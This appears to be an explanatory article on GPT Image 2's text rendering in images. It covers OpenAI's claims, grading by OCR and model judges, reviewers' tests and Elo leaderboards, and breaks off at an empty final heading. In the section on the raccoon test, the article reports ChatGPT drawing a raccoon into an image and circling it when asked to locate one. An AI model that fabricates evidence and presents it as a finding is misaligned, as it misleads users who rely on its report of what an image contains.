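# Text rendering, multilingual layout and instruction following in GPT Image 2

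## GPT Image 2 and why text in images is difficult

GPT Image 2 is an image-generation model that OpenAI released on 21 April 2026. It creates pictures from written prompts and edits pictures that users supply. For years, image generators could produce convincing landscapes and portraits but garbled the words on a shop sign. Fortune (2025) called clean text in images "a thorny problem for years" and reported that Google's Nano Banana Pro model had largely overcome it in November 2025. OpenAI promoted GPT Image 2 for jobs where text matters most. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT Images 2.0*, a company representative described the release as an aid to "real work, not just visual experimentation", and listed dense text, accurate placement of objects and a wider range of languages among the improvements.

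### The model, the product and the two modes

ChatGPT Images 2.0 is the product inside ChatGPT, and GPT Image 2 is the model underneath it, which developers can use through OpenAI's programming interface (API) as gpt-image-2. The product includes more than the image model. OpenAI's reference page for the model, *GPT-Image-2*, lists text as an input only and function calling (which lets a model use outside tools) as unsupported. A separate reasoning model therefore presumably runs the web searches that OpenAI advertises for ChatGPT Images 2.0, plans the picture and passes instructions to GPT Image 2.

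OpenAI calls that arrangement thinking mode. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), it adds reasoning and tool use to image generation, which lets the system use live web data, produce several images from one prompt and add researched detail to a bare request. Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2* reported that it can also check its own output. Instant mode has none of these features.

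On launch day, every user of ChatGPT and of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, got Instant mode, including those on the Free and Go tiers, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is better at rendering non-Latin text*. Plus, Pro and Business subscribers also got Thinking mode. In a post on X, copied by the aggregator traeai, OpenAI promised Enterprise customers access to it "soon". OpenAI also opened the API to developers that day, according to its post *Introducing gpt-image-2*. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* conflicts with both posts, since it lists Enterprise among the tiers that already had Thinking mode and gives early May as the expected opening of the API.

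The choice of mode affects what the system draws. In safety tests reported in the system card, OpenAI ran 3,112 prompts designed to provoke rule-breaking images through both modes, repeating them in thinking mode to collect enough cases. Instant mode produced a violating image 22.0% of the time and thinking mode 6.7%, because OpenAI had trained the thinking model to turn such requests into harmless ones. This matters for tests of lettering because, in thinking mode, the image model may not receive the prompt that the person typed.

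### Settings, sizes and prices

GPT Image 2 can produce images with aspect ratios from 3:1, a wide banner, to 1:3, a tall phone screen. Launch coverage gave the maximum resolution as 2K, or roughly 2,000 pixels along the longer side. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a breakthrough that could fundamentally reshape graphic generation* reported that larger API outputs were still in beta and could be inconsistent. OpenAI's current developer guide, *Image generation*, lists a maximum edge length of 3,840 pixels, with edges in multiples of 16, and a maximum total of 8,294,400 pixels, the size of one 4K frame. With thinking mode on, the model can produce up to eight images from one prompt, and OpenAI intends characters, objects and style to stay the same across the set.

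Developers also choose a quality setting (low, medium, high or auto), which matters a good deal for text. OpenAI meters images in tokens and charges $30 per million image output tokens, so readers can estimate from the price list how many tokens each setting uses.

| Quality | Price of a 1024 × 1024 image | Implied output tokens | Pixels per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $0.006 | about 200 | about 5,200 |
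| Medium | $0.053 | about 1,770 | about 590 |
| High | $0.211 | about 7,030 | about 150 |

A high-quality square image therefore uses about 35 times as many tokens as a low-quality one. OpenAI has not explained what a token represents in GPT Image 2, so the last column is only a rough guide to how finely the model can draw. It is consistent, though, with OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide*, written for a later model, which states that the quality setting governs how much fine detail, including small lettering, the model can render. A failure in small print at the low setting is therefore weak evidence of how the model performs at the high setting.

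### The line of models

OpenAI's current line of image models began in March 2025, when ChatGPT gained image generation through GPT-4o, the company's multimodal model at the time. OpenAI now counts that release as version 1.0. Developers got the same technology in April 2025 as gpt-image-1. GPT Image 1.5 followed in December 2025, and OpenAI advertised denser and smaller text when it announced the model. It made the same promise again with GPT Image 2 in April 2026.

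GPT Image 2 is no longer OpenAI's latest image model. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) announced faster generation and more precise editing on 8 September, and *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) followed on 4 November. The developer guide now lists GPT Image 2 under "earlier" models.

### Why lettering is harder than scenery

A tree can look right with its leaves in many different arrangements, but changing one digit in "Open until 9:30" gives viewers the wrong closing time. *UltraText Bench* (2026), a test of dense text in English and Chinese, starts from the problem that a missing price or an incorrect opening time changes the information in an image even when the composition and lettering look convincing.

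The chance of a mistake rises quickly with the length of the text, so an accuracy that would look excellent on a one-word sign can leave a mistake in nearly every menu. One of the benchmark's easiest prompts describes a bakery front with a shop name, a tagline, a chalkboard menu and a plate of opening hours, 423 characters in total. If a model draws each character correctly with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance of a flawless image is p^423. That is about 1.4% at p = 0.99 and about 65% at p = 0.999. Real errors cluster, since a model that loses one letter of a word often loses its neighbors too, so flawless images should be somewhat more common than under independence.

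Text is also difficult because of how the model receives words. Most language software cuts text into word pieces and replaces each with a number, which it looks up in a table. *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (2022) explains that this step removes any direct signal about the letters inside a piece. An image model may receive "bakery" as a single number and have to draw six letters in order. Language models can partly infer spelling from how pieces are used across a large body of text, but the paper found that text encoders of the size then common in image generators lacked core spelling knowledge. Image models whose encoders had access to characters rendered text markedly better, and learning to spell later from captioned pictures of words did not work as well.

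That work is four years old, and OpenAI has not disclosed how GPT Image 2 encodes its prompts. Still, OpenAI advises users of the newer 2.6 models to spell unusual words and brand names letter by letter when needed, and then check the result. This advice is consistent with the models now spelling common words reliably but not rare ones.

Even when a model has the spelling right, it still has to draw the letters, and many generators work on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder expands at the end. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), which describes an open Chinese image model, compares compressors that reduce each block of 8 by 8 pixels from 192 color values to 16 numbers, or one number for every twelve values. A patch of sky survives this easily, but small text is harder to preserve because a letter ten pixels tall covers little more than one block, and the bar that separates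 an "e" from a "c" may be only one pixel thick.

Coarser compression does more damage to text. *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) shows that weaker compressors working on blocks of 16 by 16 pixels blurred characters, merged strokes and left ghost images between letters. At 32 by 32, the competing systems turned text into fragments of noise. Qwen's own compressor kept the letters recognizable at both sizes, though a developer's comparison of its product with rivals deserves some caution. The test only compresses and restores existing pictures, so the same detail would be lost however well an image generator could spell. Small type suffers most, which is why *InsightTok* (2026), a study of compression into image tokens, reports scores for small text separately from its average over all sizes.

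Finally, a poster or an interface contains many text regions, and one model has to put each string in the right place, at the right size and on the right surface. *UltraText Bench* asks for four to twelve regions per image, and illustrates how an image can have a perfect shop name but a missing tagline, an unreadable menu and opening hours on the wrong wall. Some remedies change attention, the mechanism that links parts of the image to parts of the prompt. *UltraText Bench* cites one method that steers attention toward the quoted strings and another that adjusts it to reduce omissions in longer text. Other systems plan a box for every string in advance, or give the generator a ready-made drawing of the letters.

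The English score of one open model, Qwen-Image-2512, falls from 86.50 on the benchmark's lightest prompts to 42.86 on its heaviest. This drop can't be attributed to the number of text regions alone, since heavier prompts also contain more characters and presumably smaller type. OpenAI still lists trouble with "precise text placement and clarity" among the limitations of its GPT Image models.

### What OpenAI has disclosed about the architecture

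Two kinds of method dominate image generation, diffusion and autoregression. A diffusion model starts with random noise across the whole canvas and removes a little at each step, so broad shapes emerge first and fine strokes last. An autoregressive model produces the image as a sequence of tokens, predicting each one from the prompt and the tokens already in place, much as a language model writes a sentence. Diffusion therefore forms a whole line of text together, while autoregression forms it piece by piece, so later letters can depend on earlier ones but mistakes also stay in place and affect whatever follows. Neither method guarantees correct spelling, and some models combine the two.

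OpenAI has not disclosed which of these GPT Image 2 uses. According to The Next Web, the company called it a "generalist model" and "GPT for images" and declined to say whether it uses diffusion, autoregression or a hybrid. The developer guide comes closest to an answer, but its explanation covers only GPT Image models before gpt-image-2, which work by first producing specialized image tokens.

OpenAI still bills GPT Image 2 by the token, but this doesn't establish how the model is built. Under the older scheme, a high-quality square image took 4,160 tokens, and a portrait image with 50% more pixels took 6,240, also 50% more. With GPT Image 2, the larger portrait image costs less than the square one, at $0.165 against $0.211. Something about the token count has therefore changed, but it can't be identified from prices alone.

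Commentators have offered their own accounts of how the model works. *How the Machines Finally Learned to Draw*, an essay on Substack, describes a hybrid in which the model predicts image tokens in order and a small diffusion decoder then turns them into pixels. It also repeats a remark, reportedly from OpenAI's research team, that the architecture was "revamped from scratch". The Next Web and Neurohive's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* both attribute thinking mode to OpenAI's O-series of reasoning models, whereas the system card refers only to "our reasoning stack". The hybrid is a sensible guess that would fit how the earlier models worked, but any explanation of GPT Image 2's lettering that depends on it is at least as uncertain.

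### Two ways to grade rendered text

The older way to check text in an image is optical character recognition (OCR), software that reads the characters so that a program can compare them with the requested string. A common score counts the edits that separate the two. In the form that *InsightTok* uses,

score = 1 − D(s, ŝ) / max(l, l̂),

where D is the number of single-character changes needed to turn the correct string s into the recognized string ŝ, and l and l̂ are their lengths. If a menu should read "$4.50" and the image reads "$4.80", one character in five is wrong and the score is 0.8. That is a respectable mark for a price that is simply false, so an average of such scores can conceal exactly the errors that matter to a customer.

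OCR also misreads text. Its accuracy depends on the font, type size, language settings and kind of image, so it may read decorative lettering on a curved bottle less reliably than a scanned page. A misreading usually lowers the score of correct text, but how much this matters varies between evaluations. *Evaluating Reasoning Fidelity in Visual Text Generation* (2026) compares two OCR systems, PaddleOCR and DeepSeek-OCR, on the same task and reports consistent error rates, so the choice of OCR system hardly affected that evaluation. This agreement is reassuring, although both systems can misread the same ornate letter.

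The newer method is to have a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, score the picture against written criteria. This model judge can assess things that a transcript leaves out, such as whether the opening hours are on the door or somewhere else in the picture. Its characteristic failure is to correct misspellings silently. Because it has learned what words normally look like, it may read "restuarant" as "restaurant" and give full marks. *UltraText Bench* credits an earlier study, TypeScore, with reporting this problem.

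*Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) tested this habit directly. It compared five vision-language models with two traditional OCR systems on printed editions in Ancient Greek and Arabic, and altered characters in a controlled way. In both languages, all five models strayed further from the displayed text than either OCR system did. A model judging modern English in generated images may do better or worse than these results suggest. But generated images contain many near-words, which a model that relies on expectation will misread. OCR systems that contain a language model can make the same mistake.

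Researchers try to make judges assess text exactly as it appears in the image. *Can Unified Generation and Understanding Models Maintain Semantic Equivalence* (2026) instructs its judge "Do NOT correct errors", tells it to choose the lower score when in doubt, and gives it a reference image for comparison. However, a judge may not follow its instructions. *Vision Language Models Are Not (Yet) Spelling Correctors* (2025) reports that even the best models are worse than people at correcting misspellings in images, which gives some reason to doubt that a strict prompt is enough.

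The better safeguard is to compare a judge's marks with human ones, but that comparison only validates the judge on what the people checked. *Evaluating Reasoning Fidelity in Visual Text Generation* compared its judge, GPT-4.1, with human labels on 400 samples and found it a reliable proxy in most cases. However, the judge was asked how many characters were clearly readable, which measures text clarity, so a legible misspelling would pass. Text fidelity, meaning whether the requested characters are all there and correct, needs a separate check, and the two can move in opposite directions. In *UltraText Bench*, the faster variant of the open model Z-Image scored 3.81 points higher than its base version for clarity but 14.76 points lower for fidelity.

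## OpenAI's launch examples and claims

OpenAI introduced GPT Image 2 with a gallery of images and a livestream hosted by its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to a repost of VentureBeat's report, OpenAI gave the news site no benchmark results before the launch. Early readers therefore had to judge the text rendering from the images themselves and from what OpenAI's staff said about them.

### What OpenAI claimed

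OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.0* (2026) announced "a new era of image generation". Its most direct claim about text was that the model can render the details "that often break image models": small text, icons, interface elements, dense compositions and subtle constraints of style. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Claims ChatGPT Images 2.0 Can Think* quotes this claim at length. OpenAI also claimed "significant gains" in non-Latin text, particularly in Japanese, Korean, Chinese, Hindi and Bengali. MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 With Thinking Capabilities and Better Text Rendering* (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that the model follows detailed instructions and places and relates objects accurately. A launch post on X, which The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT Images 2.0* (2026) reproduced, promised "precise, immediately usable visuals".

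Several of these claims only compare the model with its predecessors. OpenAI's representative told Thurrott that it was "significantly better" than prior versions, which leaves open how good it is. A model that improved from one correct Bengali sign in twenty to ten would be significantly better, but half its signs would still be wrong.

OpenAI's researchers made stronger claims on the livestream. According to AiNews' *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Launch*, Kenji Hata said that producing even a single word without a typo used to be a challenge, and that typos are now difficult to find in the new model's output. Kiwhan Song credited the model with full pages of text, and even entire magazine layouts, without errors. TechRadar's *'Not just generating images. It’s thinking'* reported that Altman likened the advance to "going from GPT-3 to GPT-5 all at once". Song's statement is easy to defend if it means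 that the model can sometimes produce a perfect page, but the claim that it normally does so needs evidence of how often its pages are free of errors.

### Pages, posters and signs in the gallery

Three of the launch pictures imitate printed or handwritten material. SaveMyLeads' *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, a software vendor's summary, describes a polished magazine page about wolves, a photorealistic handwritten essay with a coffee stain, and a cinematic poster in the style of the 1960s French New Wave. The magazine page tests whether the model can fit running text around photographs and headings. The essay is harder to grade because handwriting varies, and a malformed letter can look like hasty writing. The poster is mainly a test of style. It may be the retro film poster that PetaPixel printed, which has black-and-white cut-out figures, bold colored shapes and only three short lines of text, too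 little to test the model's spelling much.

Another magazine page spells "GPT IMAGE" in food. Noreika's *10 Cool AI Generated Images from ChatGPT Images 2.0* (2026), a post on the SentiSight.ai website, lists pasta, coffee beans, sliced fruit and herbs among the ingredients and describes every character as legible. Noreika writes that earlier models tended to produce food that only vaguely resembled letters. Eight letters are a weak test of spelling, but the picture shows that the model can form letter shapes from unrelated objects.

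The widest range of scripts appears in a page-sized photograph of an Indian bookshop. In the prompt, reproduced in Nanobits' newsletter *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, OpenAI requested invented books about art with covers in Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Telugu, Tamil, Urdu, Gujarati, Kannada and Odia. These nine languages use eight scripts, since Hindi and Marathi share Devanagari. OpenAI also asked for the covers to look like real books rather than a matching set, with all text clearly visible and "OpenAI" as the publisher.

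PetaPixel describes nine books in three rows, so the count appears to be right. OpenAI's prompt gave exact wording only for the publisher's name and left the titles to the model. A reader of Odia could judge whether the Odia title makes sense, but nobody can score it for text fidelity because OpenAI requested no specific title to compare it with.

In the lecture-hall picture, a professor gestures at a projected slide while students take notes. The slide lists features of the model and contains a smaller picture of the same room, which Noreika presents as a feat of consistency. PetaPixel gives the slide's title as "GPT ImagenGen 2", which looks like a misspelling, since OpenAI elsewhere calls its image system ImageGen. The extra "n" could be in the picture or only in PetaPixel's caption. Without the prompt, it is hard to know what OpenAI requested.

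Two pictures contain mathematical proofs, in which one wrong symbol can ruin the argument. One shows a classroom chalkboard with diagrams and algebra proving that sums of consecutive odd numbers, starting from 1, are perfect squares (1 + 3 + 5 = 9, for example). The other shows Cantor's diagonal argument, a proof that some infinite sets are larger than others, in notation that Noreika calls accurate. Both proofs are textbook material and probably appeared many times in the model's training data, so the pictures are better evidence that the model can write legible notation than that it can lay out an unfamiliar argument.

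Much of the remaining gallery was advertising. PetaPixel's selection includes a Korean advertisement for a stay in a hanok (a traditional house), an announcement of a matcha café opening in Brooklyn Heights, and a poster of the "6 Biggest Design Trends in 2025", which lists six trends.

### Demonstrations on the livestream

Gabe Goh, another OpenAI researcher, turned a photograph of his team into a magazine cover in Instant mode. Trilogy AI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Explained* says the cover demonstrates deliberate text placement and dense design that doesn't become gibberish. Instant mode also produced a sheet of eight summer outfits from a portrait. The team then chose one outfit and developed it into a fashion spread through follow-up requests.

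To demonstrate fine detail, OpenAI showed an image of a pile of rice with text on a single grain. Trilogy AI calls this partly spectacle. The difficulty depends on how large the grain appears in the image. A ten-letter phrase gets 40 pixels per letter on a grain 400 pixels long, which is more than the small print on many menus gets, but only 6 on a grain 60 pixels long, which is very hard to render legibly.

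The multilingual demonstrations included a Japanese bakery poster with text in hiragana, one of the Japanese syllabaries, and OpenAI's logo worked into a piece of bread. The team later used the poster as the source for a sheet of logo ideas. Nithanth Kudige showed a recipe in Hindi with dense text and, according to AiNews, no visible errors. A typography poster combined text in several languages and scripts, including French, Chinese and Japanese. Mixing scripts poses a separate challenge because the model has to switch between character sets while keeping the design coherent.

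Boyuan Chen explained why OpenAI considered multilingual text hard to render. In AiNews' paraphrase, he said that Hindi, Chinese, Korean and Japanese each have thousands of characters, compared with 26 in English, and that earlier models struggled to memorize them. He said the new model can fill entire pages in these languages without errors. As AiNews reports it, the explanation fits Chinese and the Chinese characters in Japanese but is wrong about Hindi. Hindi's script, Devanagari, has only a few dozen basic letters, and it is hard to render because they join and change shape. Korean is in between because its small alphabet combines into thousands of syllable blocks. Success in Chinese is therefore weak evidence of success in Hindi, even though OpenAI grouped them together.

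Neither account of the livestream carefully checks the text. AiNews acknowledges writing help from Claude and ChatGPT. Trilogy AI's closing note attributes several details to a caption transcript "you pasted in chat", which suggests that a chatbot drafted the article from the captions. Captions record what the presenters said about the Hindi recipe, but can't show whether a vowel sign is missing from it.

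### What OpenAI showed in thinking mode

OpenAI used thinking mode for some demonstrations, including a three-page manga made from one selfie and one prompt, with characters and drawing style that stayed recognizable across the pages. The Decoder also lists page-long manga made from a single picture among OpenAI's examples of the mode. A free user who tried the manga prompt in Instant mode would not be repeating the demonstration. The coverage does not give a mode for the rice grain, the Japanese poster or the Hindi recipe.

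In another demonstration, the system collected social media reactions to the model's codename, "Duct Tape", and arranged them in one image with a QR code. Team members scanned the code during the stream, and it opened ChatGPT. This is the only launch example with a clear pass or fail result. But QR codes include spare data that lets phones read them despite some errors, so a successful scan doesn't prove that every square was correct.

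The caption on OpenAI's merchandise poster suggests that the model needed far less direction than it got. OpenAI told the system to search its online shop and lay out the goods under the title "Thinking Mode Searches", with a specified subtitle and caption. PetaPixel describes the result as including a jersey, a hoodie, a cap, notebooks and two mugs. The caption begins with the word "Prompt" and continues with a one-line request for a poster about merchandise on the official website. The prompt that Nanobits reproduces is several times longer and dictates the wording, the order of the text and the aspect ratio.

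### The launch of GPT Image 1.5

OpenAI's launch examples for GPT Image 1.5, published four months earlier, were easier to check. The announcement, which survives in Hindi as *नई ChatGPT इमेजेस आ गई हैं* ("The new ChatGPT Images is here"), gives English prompts beside many of the results. One prompt specifies the contents of all 36 cells in a six-by-six grid, including a beach ball, a mute icon, the word "miracle", the letter Z and the number 13. OpenAI published the older model's attempt alongside GPT Image 1.5's, so a reader can score each out of 36.

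OpenAI tested dense text by having the image model render an article in a newspaper lying on a desk. The article was about OpenAI's GPT-5.2 language model and included a table with ten rows and twenty percentages. The prompt told the model to preserve all the content, formatting and numbers exactly. A second prompt used an article about the image model itself, GPT Image 1.5. Readers can measure text fidelity in these examples because the correct text is on the page next to the picture.

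OpenAI reran many examples from its first image launch and reported clear improvement, but acknowledged that the results were still not perfect. It judged a poster of deep-sea creatures to be about 70% right, with some scientific inaccuracies left. Readers can find the mistakes in these examples, but the examples are OpenAI's own and don't show how often the model succeeds.

### What a chosen example can establish

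A correct picture shows that the model can produce such a picture, which is informative for some of the launch examples. If the bookshop covers are correct, the model can draw eight scripts, since a system that had never learned Odia letters, for example, would not get them right by luck.

Readers can't tell from a chosen picture how often the model succeeds unless they know how many attempts were made. Suppose the model produces a flawless version of a poster one time in ten. Someone who makes twenty versions has an 88% chance of getting at least one flawless copy to publish (1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88), while a customer who makes a single version has a 10% chance.

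The longer the text, the harder it is to hide a model's errors by showing only its best attempt. The bakery scene in *UltraText Bench* has 423 characters. If errors are again assumed to be independent, a model with 95% accuracy per character has about a four in ten billion chance of a flawless copy, so no realistic number of attempts would produce one. If the best of a hundred attempts is flawless, accuracy is probably close to 99%. A flawless page of dense text is therefore good evidence of skill, even if it was picked from many attempts, provided that somebody has checked every character. But a model with 99% accuracy would average about four mistakes per attempt.

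Live demonstrations leave less room for picking the best results if the model generates the images on the spot, although presenters can rehearse their prompts. A handful of successes is still weak evidence, because a model that succeeds only 55% of the time will get five out of five right about one time in twenty.

Goh said on the livestream that once people have seen enough of the new model's work, they start to notice flaws in older images that they had missed. The same could well happen to the launch gallery of GPT Image 2, which is another reason for caution.

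### The limits OpenAI acknowledged

OpenAI named three kinds of weakness at launch, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Images 2.0, Bringing Reasoning to AI Image Creation* (2026). The model can struggle with tasks that need a precise model of the physical world, such as origami guides, Rubik's Cubes and surfaces that are angled, hidden or reversed. Dense or repetitive textures such as sand can be too hard for it. Diagram labels may need human review, especially when they depend on exact arrows and references to parts.

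Two of the listed weaknesses affect text, although misspelling is not on the list. Problems with angled surfaces can affect the text on shop signs, book spines and packaging, which often sit at an angle to the viewer. Problems with arrows can make a diagram wrong even when its labels are spelled correctly, for example if the arrow from "valve" ends at the pump.

OpenAI is more cautious about layout in its developer documentation. Besides the trouble with text placement and clarity, it warns that its GPT Image models may have difficulty placing elements precisely in "structured or layout-sensitive compositions" and may fail to keep recurring characters or brand elements consistent across images. These warnings are in tension with the launch claims about accurate placement and sets of matching images. However, they cover all GPT Image models, and OpenAI used the same wording in September, before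 the 2.6 models came out, so they may be standing cautions rather than findings specific to GPT Image 2.

### Advice on prompting for exact text

OpenAI's prompting advice also hints at where text goes wrong. OpenAI had earlier guidance for gpt-image-2, which i-SCOOP summarized when that model was the recommended default for new projects, but the current prompting guide covers the 2.6 models. In it, OpenAI tells users to put the required wording in quotation marks, describe its position and typography, and state how many times it should appear. For small text, dense information or several fonts, OpenAI suggests comparing the medium and high quality settings.

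It also recommends asking for no extra text. The model does add unrequested words, and some customers like this. Noreika quotes Dwayne Koh, a creative strategist at the design company Canva, who was pleased that GPT Image 2 had added a "viral on TikTok" sticker that his team hadn't considered. An unrequested claim would be a fault on a price list or a safety notice. For slides and charts, OpenAI wants users to supply the numbers and labels, then check each number and any percentage the model has added. Its sample prompt for a biology diagram includes an instruction to avoid tiny text, which is sensible, though OpenAI advertised small text as one of the model's abilities in April.

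OpenAI comes closest to measuring reliability in its instructions for comparing settings, where it advises developers to repeat each request, compare how often the output meets their criteria, and track the cost per accepted image. GPT Image 2 charges $0.211 for a high-quality square image, so a developer who can use only half the results pays about $0.42 per usable image, not counting the time spent checking the results.

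## Reviewers' tests and public preference votes

Journalists and bloggers began trying their own prompts on GPT Image 2 and publishing the results on launch day. They could include pictures that OpenAI would not have put in its gallery. Visitors to two voting websites also compared the model's images with its rivals' tens of thousands of times. The voters preferred GPT Image 2 to Google's Nano Banana 2, by a wide margin on one of the sites, but two reviewers who compared the same models split their rounds almost evenly between the two.

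### Which articles tested the model

Much of the launch coverage contains no test. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT just launched Images 2.0, and it finally fixes warped text* repeats OpenAI's list of improvements and illustrates it with OpenAI's pictures. Amanda Caswell, who wrote the article, separately ran a comparison for the same site, and only that comparison is evidence about the model.

Other articles add a few tests to their coverage of the announcement. The Decoder asked for a monkey with a pink banana sitting on a tiger, and behind them a horse riding an astronaut. Both Instant and thinking mode got the picture right. The prompt included several reminders, partly in capitals, that the horse is the rider, so the test doesn't show whether the model would follow a brief instruction. Before the release, Engadget asked for a pixel-art cat, a transparent version of the same picture and a four-page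 manga. The cat changed slightly in the transparent version, which the reviewer counted as a departure from the prompt. Neither publication asked for exact wording, so these tests reveal little about text rendering.

According to CW Pakistan, ZDNET's reviewer found that a pre-release build of GPT Image 2 struggled to reproduce specific logos. Results improved significantly when the reviewer used the public release with reasoning turned on and uploaded the ZDNET logo with the prompts. Because the reviewer changed the build and supplied the logo at the same time, the improvement may have come more from the uploaded file than from the newer model.

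### Posters, newspapers and infographics

Ina Fried had access to the model for a day before writing Axios' *Hands-on with ChatGPT's powerful new image engine* (2026). She liked its poster for a fictional look-alike contest for her colleague Mike Allen and its infographic arguing against candy corn. The model also turned family sports photographs into trading cards, with names, positions and team logos taken from the uniforms.

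Fried's mock newspaper went less well. She asked for a front page based on the latest Axios headlines, and the first attempt failed because the system fetched old articles. The second used current stories, but the page looked more like a mock-up than a finished newspaper. A mahjong cheat sheet was accurate but lacked polish. Fried reported no garbled letters in any of these.

The most careful account of a single document comes from TidBITS's *Release Your Inner Art Director with Improved ChatGPT Image Generation* (2026). The writer, who edits the Apple newsletter, gave ChatGPT a link to an article about Apple's quarterly results and asked in one sentence for a letter-sized infographic. The first version had every number right and a decent layout. He still found plenty to correct:

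- A circular chart showed the shares of the iPhone and of Services but left out Apple's other products, which made it misleading.
- The label "Wearables, Home & Accessories" was awkwardly long.
- The section on regions had written highlights where he wanted revenue figures.
- Apple's forecast for the next quarter appeared under "Constraints and Risks", where two of the blocks were both about memory.

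None of these is a spelling mistake, and software that compared the lettering with the article could have passed the whole page. An editor caught them because he knew what the chart was meant to show. He needed "a few more tries" to get an acceptable version, and had to supply Apple's financial statement because the article gave regional revenue only as a chart. His corrections also shifted icons and changed font sizes elsewhere on the page.

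### Rounds against Nano Banana 2

Caswell gave seven prompts to ChatGPT Images 2.0 and Nano Banana 2 for the Tom's Guide article *I tested ChatGPT Images 2.0 vs. Nano Banana*, and ChatGPT won 4–3. One prompt asked for twelve apothecary bottles, each with a different fictional remedy handwritten on its label. Caswell gave ChatGPT that round for lighting, legibility and closeness to the prompt, but did not report whether there were twelve bottles or whether she had checked the spelling on each label. The prompt supplied only two sample names, so most of the labels can't be scored for text fidelity. The same is true of the titles in OpenAI's bookshop picture.

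In a different round, Caswell asked for a drop of mercury hitting black marble with a window reflected in it, and ChatGPT lost because it left out the reflection. It also lost the round for a dogs' birthday party, where the story was supposed to depend on a golden retriever supervising from the corner. ChatGPT placed a larger retriever at the right edge, but Caswell thought the picture was just a generic dog party. Both models drew a "HAPPY BARKDAY" banner, although the pun wasn't in the prompt.

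Liz Ticong (2026) ran six prompts for eWeek in *ChatGPT Images 2.0 vs Nano Banana 2* and preferred Google's Nano Banana 2 in four. Her interface test asked for the opening screen of a business website, with a headline, supporting text and a button on the left and an illustration on the right. Nano Banana 2 kept to that layout, while ChatGPT produced a fuller landing page with navigation and dashboard panels she had not requested. She called ChatGPT's page impressive but gave the round to Google because a designer who has settled on a layout would have to remove the additions.

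The two reviewers reacted in opposite ways when the model added things they hadn't asked for. When Caswell asked for a cutaway drawing of a giant pocket watch, ChatGPT added labels and a small diagram of each floor, and she counted the diagrams in its favor. Ticong marked down the extra panels on the web page and the extra objects in a rainy café scene. Caswell's verdict is more relevant to readers who want the model to contribute ideas, and Ticong's to those who want it to follow a specification.

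Scores can also hide an error the reviewer noticed. In Analytics Vidhya's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 vs Nano Banana 2*, Google's model added a company name, speakers and a date to a banner, and the date was wrong. ChatGPT's banner had better colors and a simpler design. The reviewer gave both models a point "to keep it fair", although a wrong date would make an event banner useless. ChatGPT won the next round, in which it had to turn the banner into a vertical advertisement, remove the date and time, and add three short bullet points.

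These tests can also be difficult to repeat. In her verdict on a Martian farmers' market, Caswell quotes a request for "many small characters and props", but the prompt she printed doesn't include those words, so she may have used a different one.

### A hidden raccoon and the quality setting

In *Where's the raccoon with the ham radio?*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) asked GPT Image 2 for a crowded picture in the style of the *Where's Waldo?* books, with a raccoon holding a ham radio hidden in it. At the default settings, the model drew the crowd and a radio booth, but neither Willison nor Anthropic's Claude model could find a raccoon. When he chose high quality and a size of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, it drew a raccoon with a radio at the bottom left. Willison praised this image for combining detail with text.

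The successful image used 13,342 output tokens and cost about 40 cents. Willison changed the quality and size together and made one image with each combination, so either setting or luck could explain the raccoon. Size may have mattered, judging by the token count. The image had about 620 pixels per token, close to the 590 of a medium-quality square image and far from the 150 of a high-quality one. If more tokens per pixel mean more detail, the "high" setting gives much less detail per pixel at the largest size, which would matter for small print on a big poster.

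A reader on the forum Hacker News then gave ChatGPT one of the pictures in which Willison had found no raccoon and asked for a red circle around the animal. ChatGPT added a raccoon to the picture and circled it. It could likewise add an allergy warning to a menu when a user asks it to point one out, so the original file needs checking by other means.

### Kittl's 200 prompts

Kittl, a design platform that offers GPT Image 2 to its customers, ran the largest of these trials, with about 200 prompts between the launch and May. It rated the model 4.61 out of 5 overall and 4.9 for text, and said that complex infographics, packaging and interface mock-ups come out right without repeated attempts. Kittl has a commercial interest in that conclusion, which fits poorly with two other tests: TidBITS needed extra rounds, and Ticong's web page included navigation that the prompt hadn't requested.

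Kittl's prompts were demanding. One described a brand-identity board with sixteen sections, including a price tag with a product code, a price in yen and a barcode. Another required four type styles on one small spice tin. Kittl published GPT Image 2's pictures beside Nano Banana 2's, so readers can look for errors themselves.

The errors Kittl admits to are more informative than its scores, since it had no commercial reason to invent them. It found that the model occasionally swapped letters near the end of text blocks longer than 100 words and sometimes merged joined letters incorrectly in decorative scripts. Errors this rare are compatible with a score of 4.9, but the score combines spelling, legibility and choice of font, so a buyer who cares about text fidelity can't tell how much of it comes from attractive type.

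### How votes become a rating

Public votes provide many more trials than reviewers' tests. On Arena, a website that ranks AI models by public vote, visitors see two images made from the same prompt and pick the one they prefer without knowing which models made them. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* works the same way. Each site converts the votes into Elo ratings, which were devised for chess. Beating a highly rated model raises a model's rating more than beating a low-rated one, and the final ratings are those whose predicted win rates best match the votes.

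On the standard Elo scale, the chance that a voter prefers model A, rated R_A, to model B, rated R_B, is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Arena (2026) announced a score of 1,512 for GPT Image 2 at launch, 242 points above second-placed Nano Banana 2 with web search, which puts Google's model at 1,270. Under the Elo formula, voters would be expected to choose GPT Image 2 in 1/(1 + 10^(−242/400)), or about 80%, of direct contests between the two.

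The formula uses only the difference between scores, so a score can only be interpreted relative to others on the same board. Artificial Analysis scored GPT Image 2 at 1,339 around the middle of 2026 and at 1,171 after September, although the model had not become worse. On the later board, the open model FLUX.2 [dev] has a score of exactly 1,000 with no margin of error, which suggests that Artificial Analysis now fixes its score there and rates the other models relative to it.

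### The lead at launch

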